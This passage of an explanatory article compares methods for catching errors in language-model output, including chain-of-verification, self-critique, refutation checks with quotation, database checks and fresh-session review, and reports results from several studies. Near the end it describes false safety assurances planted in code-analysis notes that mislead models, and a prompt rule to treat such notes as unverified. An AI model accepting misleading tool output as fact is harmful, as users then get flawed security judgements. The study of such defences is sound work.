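2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers each question. Here it answers that she was born in Chicago.
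4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a new list without her.

In the stricter versions, the model answers the questions without seeing the draft, because models tend to repeat what is in their prompt. The question itself can also contain the claim, as in "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" The researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to answer yes to such questions whether or not the claim was true. In their tests, open questions did slightly better than yes/no questions when the model answered each one in a separate prompt, but the type of question made no difference when the model could see the draft.

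In a refutation check, the model sees the claim and may invent an objection to it. Chain-of-verification avoids this because the model that answers the question does not know the claim, so it can neither agree with it nor object to it.

The original experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, without a search tool. On lists like the one above, the share of correct names rose from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68. The average number of correct names also fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss relatively small.

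The trade-off was better in biographies, where the share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%. Multiplying these shares by the average number of facts suggests that a biography lost, on average, about half a correct fact and nearly four wrong ones. Hiding the draft accounted for only part of the gain, since the method reached 60.8% with the draft visible and 63.7% with it hidden. The further rise to 71.4% came from adding a separate call for each question to compare the answer with the draft. That call serves much the same purpose as the judge in a refutation check.

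Chain-of-verification worked in these tests because the model often gave the right answer when asked directly. Only about 17% of the names in its lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the verification questions correctly. The method cannot help with a fact that the model can't recall even when asked directly.

Developers can also train a model to follow a similar routine. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained small models to answer a trivia question, pose and answer a related question, answer the original again, and abstain if the two answers to the original differed. For Gemma-2-9B, wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 9.7% of all questions, while correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. This routine puts the burden of proof on the answer, because the model withholds any answer it cannot reproduce.

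### One error, three methods

Suppose the summary of the drug trial says, "Treatment lasted twelve months," but the report says, "Treatment lasted twelve weeks." To make the comparison fair, assume all three methods can use the report.

In self-critique, the model rereads its summary with an instruction such as "Review this summary and fix any problems." It will catch the error if it checks the length of treatment against the report, but the instruction doesn't tell it to do that. The sentence reads well, so the model may instead suggest mentioning the number of hospitals.

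Suppose a draft says treatment lasted twelve months, but the report says twelve weeks. In chain-of-verification, the model generates the question "How long did treatment last?", answers it from the report, and finds the error by comparing the answer with the draft. It will miss the error if it never generates a question about the length of treatment. It may also miss the error if it generates the question "Did treatment last twelve months?" and is too quick to answer yes.

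In a refutation check, the model first establishes that any treatment length other than the one claimed would make the claim false. It then quotes "Treatment lasted twelve weeks." A program finds the sentence in the report, and the judge confirms that it conflicts with the claim. The check could fail if the model quoted only "by week twelve the two groups did not differ". Those words are in the report, but they don't rule out that treatment continued after week twelve.

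Chain-of-verification with access to the source can catch some errors that the quotation rule cannot, such as the invented Swiss foundation. The model would generate a question about who paid for the study, find no answer in the report, and could then drop the claim. This works only if the model marks the answer as missing instead of guessing.

Without the report, none of the methods could reliably catch either error, because the model would have no information about this trial and a refutation check would have no text to quote.

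| | Self-critique | Chain-of-verification | Refutation check with the quotation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What is wrong with this answer? | What is the fact? | Which passage shows that this claim is false? |
| Evidence available | The draft and the model's memory, plus any source still in the prompt | The model's memory, or a source if the developer adds one | A source, such as a document |
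| What a rejection must contain | Nothing in particular | An answer that disagrees with the draft | A passage that conflicts with the claim |
| Default when nothing is settled | The model decides | The model decides when it rewrites the draft | The claim stands |
| Number of calls for n claims | 3, plus 2 for each further round | Up to 2n + 3 | Up to 2n + 2 |
| Typical failure | Approves a wrong answer or replaces a correct one | Asks no question about the error or repeats it | Accepts a claim that the source does not address |

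For a draft with ten claims, one round of self-critique would need three calls, chain-of-verification 23 and the refutation check at most 22. These counts include writing the draft. The count for chain-of-verification assumes one question per claim and a separate comparison for each answer. The refutation check's count covers splitting the draft, one search per claim and one judgement for each claim with a quotation. Searching for passages that support each claim as well would take more calls. Developers can combine steps to save calls, but the model then sees material that it would not see in the stricter versions.

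### What the chemistry comparison shows

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested self-critique, chain-of-verification and database checks on the same questions. They gave 528 prompts about compounds and materials to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The main results concern molecular formulas, space groups (which classify the symmetry of crystals) and formation energies (the energy change when a material forms from its elements).

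For the database check, a program extracts the value from the model's answer and compares it with the value in the database. If they differ, the program gives the model the database value and asks it to answer again. Self-critique and chain-of-verification had no access to the databases. The table shows how many answers with a readable value were wrong.

| Method | Molecular formula | Space group | Formation energy |
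|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 21.7% | 5.8% | 31.3% |
| Self-critique | Changed by at most 1 point | Changed by at most 1 point | 38% |
| Chain-of-verification | 18.8% | 6.0% | 29.5% |
| Database check | 4% | No significant change | 24% |

The formation-energy results for self-critique and chain-of-verification are not comparable. About a quarter of chain-of-verification answers used a typographic minus sign that the grading program misread. Polat and colleagues corrected for this in chain-of-verification's 29.5% error rate, but not in the 38% for self-critique. Some of self-critique's apparent harm may therefore come from formatting.

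Self-critique prompts a model for faults and chain-of-verification prompts it with neutral questions, but neither made much difference, probably because the models had not learned the facts. Without a check, the models got every formula right for the best-known compounds but got 58% wrong in the group with the most recent ones. Asking again in a different way cannot supply a formula that a model never learned. This also explains why chain-of-verification did much better in 2023, when the test questions covered facts that the model had often learned.

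The database check differs from the other two methods in more than its access to evidence. A program compares the values, so no model has to judge whether they conflict, and the model receives the correct value. Polat and colleagues describe the error rate after such a check with this formula:

e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d r_p) + (1 − e₀)φρ

Here e₀ is the error rate before the check, r_d is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and r_p is the share of flagged wrong answers that the model then corrects. In the second term, which covers harm to correct answers, φ is the share of correct answers that the check wrongly flags, and ρ is the share of those that the model then gets wrong. For molecular formulas, e₀ was 0.22, r_d was 0.82 and r_p was 0.97. If the harm is negligible, the formula gives an error rate of 4.5%, close to the 4% observed.

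Models corrected 80% to 97% of the errors that the program flagged, so the main limit was detection. For formation energies, the program flagged only 19% of the wrong answers. Polat and colleagues therefore added a second detector, which ran the same question through the model eight times and flagged answers that varied too much. This raised detection to about 94% but did not improve accuracy. The detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers, and it could not supply the correct value. When the models answered again after a flag, they were right only 46% of the time.

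For formation energies, supplying the facts at the start worked far better than the database check. When the prompt contained the correct value and an instruction to restate it, 1.0% of all answers were wrong or lacked a readable value, compared with 33% for the database check. The model only had to copy a number, so this is an upper limit on how much supplying the facts can help. When a retrieval program had to find the values, it found them for only 23 of the 101 materials, and the error rate did not improve.

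The study is good evidence that a checker needs facts the model lacks, but it doesn't show that the form of the question is unimportant. It tested neither a refutation prompt nor a quotation rule, and it never let self-critique or chain-of-verification use the databases. In BlackSwan, where every version of the checker could look things up, searching for failures instead of confirmation added at most 5.6 points.

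A strong model's memory can also partly replace a database. A separate model without tools caught 71% of the wrong formulas, and 86% of its flags were correct. It could not supply the correct formula, but that matters less to a developer who only wants to delete wrong claims.

Even reliable reference data can lead to false rejections. When the program checked band gaps, an electrical property of materials, against a single database, it flagged 116 values as wrong, but 107 of them were correct measurements. The database contained calculated band gaps, which are typically lower than measured ones. A quoted counterexample can cause the same error if its number differs from the claim's because the two describe different quantities.

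Correcting individual facts also did not improve answers that depended on further calculation. On 52 tasks such as working out a compound's molar mass from its formula, the share of correct final answers went from 83% to 80% with the database check, a change that could be due to chance. Most flags were for facts that did not affect the answer. Accuracy rose to 90% when the program also checked the final result.

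The benefit also depends on the model. For formulas, almost all of the improvement came from DeepSeek v4 Pro, whose error rate fell from 20% to 2%, and Qwen3-235B, whose rate fell from 46% to 1%. GPT-5.5 got only 1% of the formulas wrong without any check.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

A refutation check usually runs in a separate call that doesn't see the conversation where the model wrote the text. Self-critique often runs in the same conversation, where the model's earlier reasoning may bias the review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested how much this matters by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors.

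In the table, precision refers to the reported faults and recall to the planted errors.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New session with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| New session with only the text | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The fresh review's lead of 1.5 points over a single review in the same session could easily be luck. It clearly beat a second review in the same session, but the two also differed in the language of the review. The first version of the paper reported a significant lead over a single review as well, but Song withdrew that finding after discovering that the records of one run might not be genuine model output.

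Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. The precision figures probably understate the reviewers' accuracy, because real faults that Song had not planted counted as false alarms. The results also provide little evidence about whether a fresh session helps a model find its own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) addresses this more directly by comparing how often models correct an error in their own output with how often they correct the same error in text from someone else. According to Song, the average "blind spot" rate was 64.5% across fourteen open models not trained to reason at length.

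Using a different model may help more than starting a new session. In a follow-up with the same texts, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

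Chain-of-verification hides more from the model than a fresh session does. A reviewer in a fresh session doesn't see the conversation but still reads the text, which may sway its judgment. When chain-of-verification puts a verification question in a separate prompt, the model answering it sees neither the conversation nor the text. A refutation check has to show the model the claim it is asked to refute.

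### Starting from a wrong answer

Checking a wrong answer can help a model solve a problem, even if nobody believed the answer. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025), Wu and Yao gave models a problem and a possible answer, and told them to verify the answer before solving the problem. The suggested answer was "1" for every maths problem and a random option for multiple-choice questions.

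One of their examples is the well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents. If the model has to start by checking whether the ball costs $1, it works out that the bat would cost $2 and the two together $3, which is too much. By then it has written down both conditions of the puzzle and is more likely to find the correct answer, 5 cents.

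Models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters did better with the prompt than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but generated roughly 20% to 50% more text. Gains were larger in maths than on GPQA Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions depend more on knowledge. With the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 94.9% on GPQA Diamond and made about 30% fewer errors, a difference of only about four answers on the 198-question set.

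Wu and Yao offer a proof that checking first can only improve the odds of a correct answer. The proof assumes that a model will follow every condition it has written down, which models do not always do. They also analyse cases in which the prompt turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

Because the suggested answer is nearly always wrong, the model in effect starts by refuting it. This helps the model solve the problem, but the experiment does not measure how well models find errors in finished work. A repeated version of the method, in which the model sees only its previous answer in each round, also did much better than self-critique that kept all the earlier reasoning in the prompt. Self-critique's performance collapsed as that reasoning accumulated.

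### The closest test of quoting

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, came closer to testing a quotation requirement, though they did not test self-critique or chain-of-verification. They asked models whether C and C++ functions had security flaws and supplied notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes falsely claimed that the function contained a safety check, for example by citing a line that only returned an error code. These claims could be refuted from the code itself.

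One version of the prompt told DeepSeek's chat model to treat the notes as unverified and to quote the code before relying on any of them. When the notes were false, this raised the share of flawed functions it caught by 11 percentage points, but the test used only 83 functions, so the gain could be due to chance. Another version used a separate call to check each note against the code and quote the deciding line. The main prompt then listed the refuted notes as contradicted by the code. On new functions, this raised the share of flaws caught from 54% to 66%, and it did no harm when the notes were true. For a second model, qwen-plus, the share rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant.

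The results suggest that a separate check is more dependable than an extra instruction, but they do not isolate the effect of quoting. Both versions involved quotations, and the researchers tested them on different functions. The separate check also wrongly rejected some true notes. When Liu and Gao had DeepSeek's model check notes on the first set of functions, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 2% of the true ones, but also 45% of the true warnings.

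Liu and Gao's results also give a reason not to rank such methods by scores from different benchmarks. A prompt that presented the notes as claims to verify raised the share of flaws caught from 64% to 82% on the functions they had used to choose the prompt. On new functions, the share rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance.
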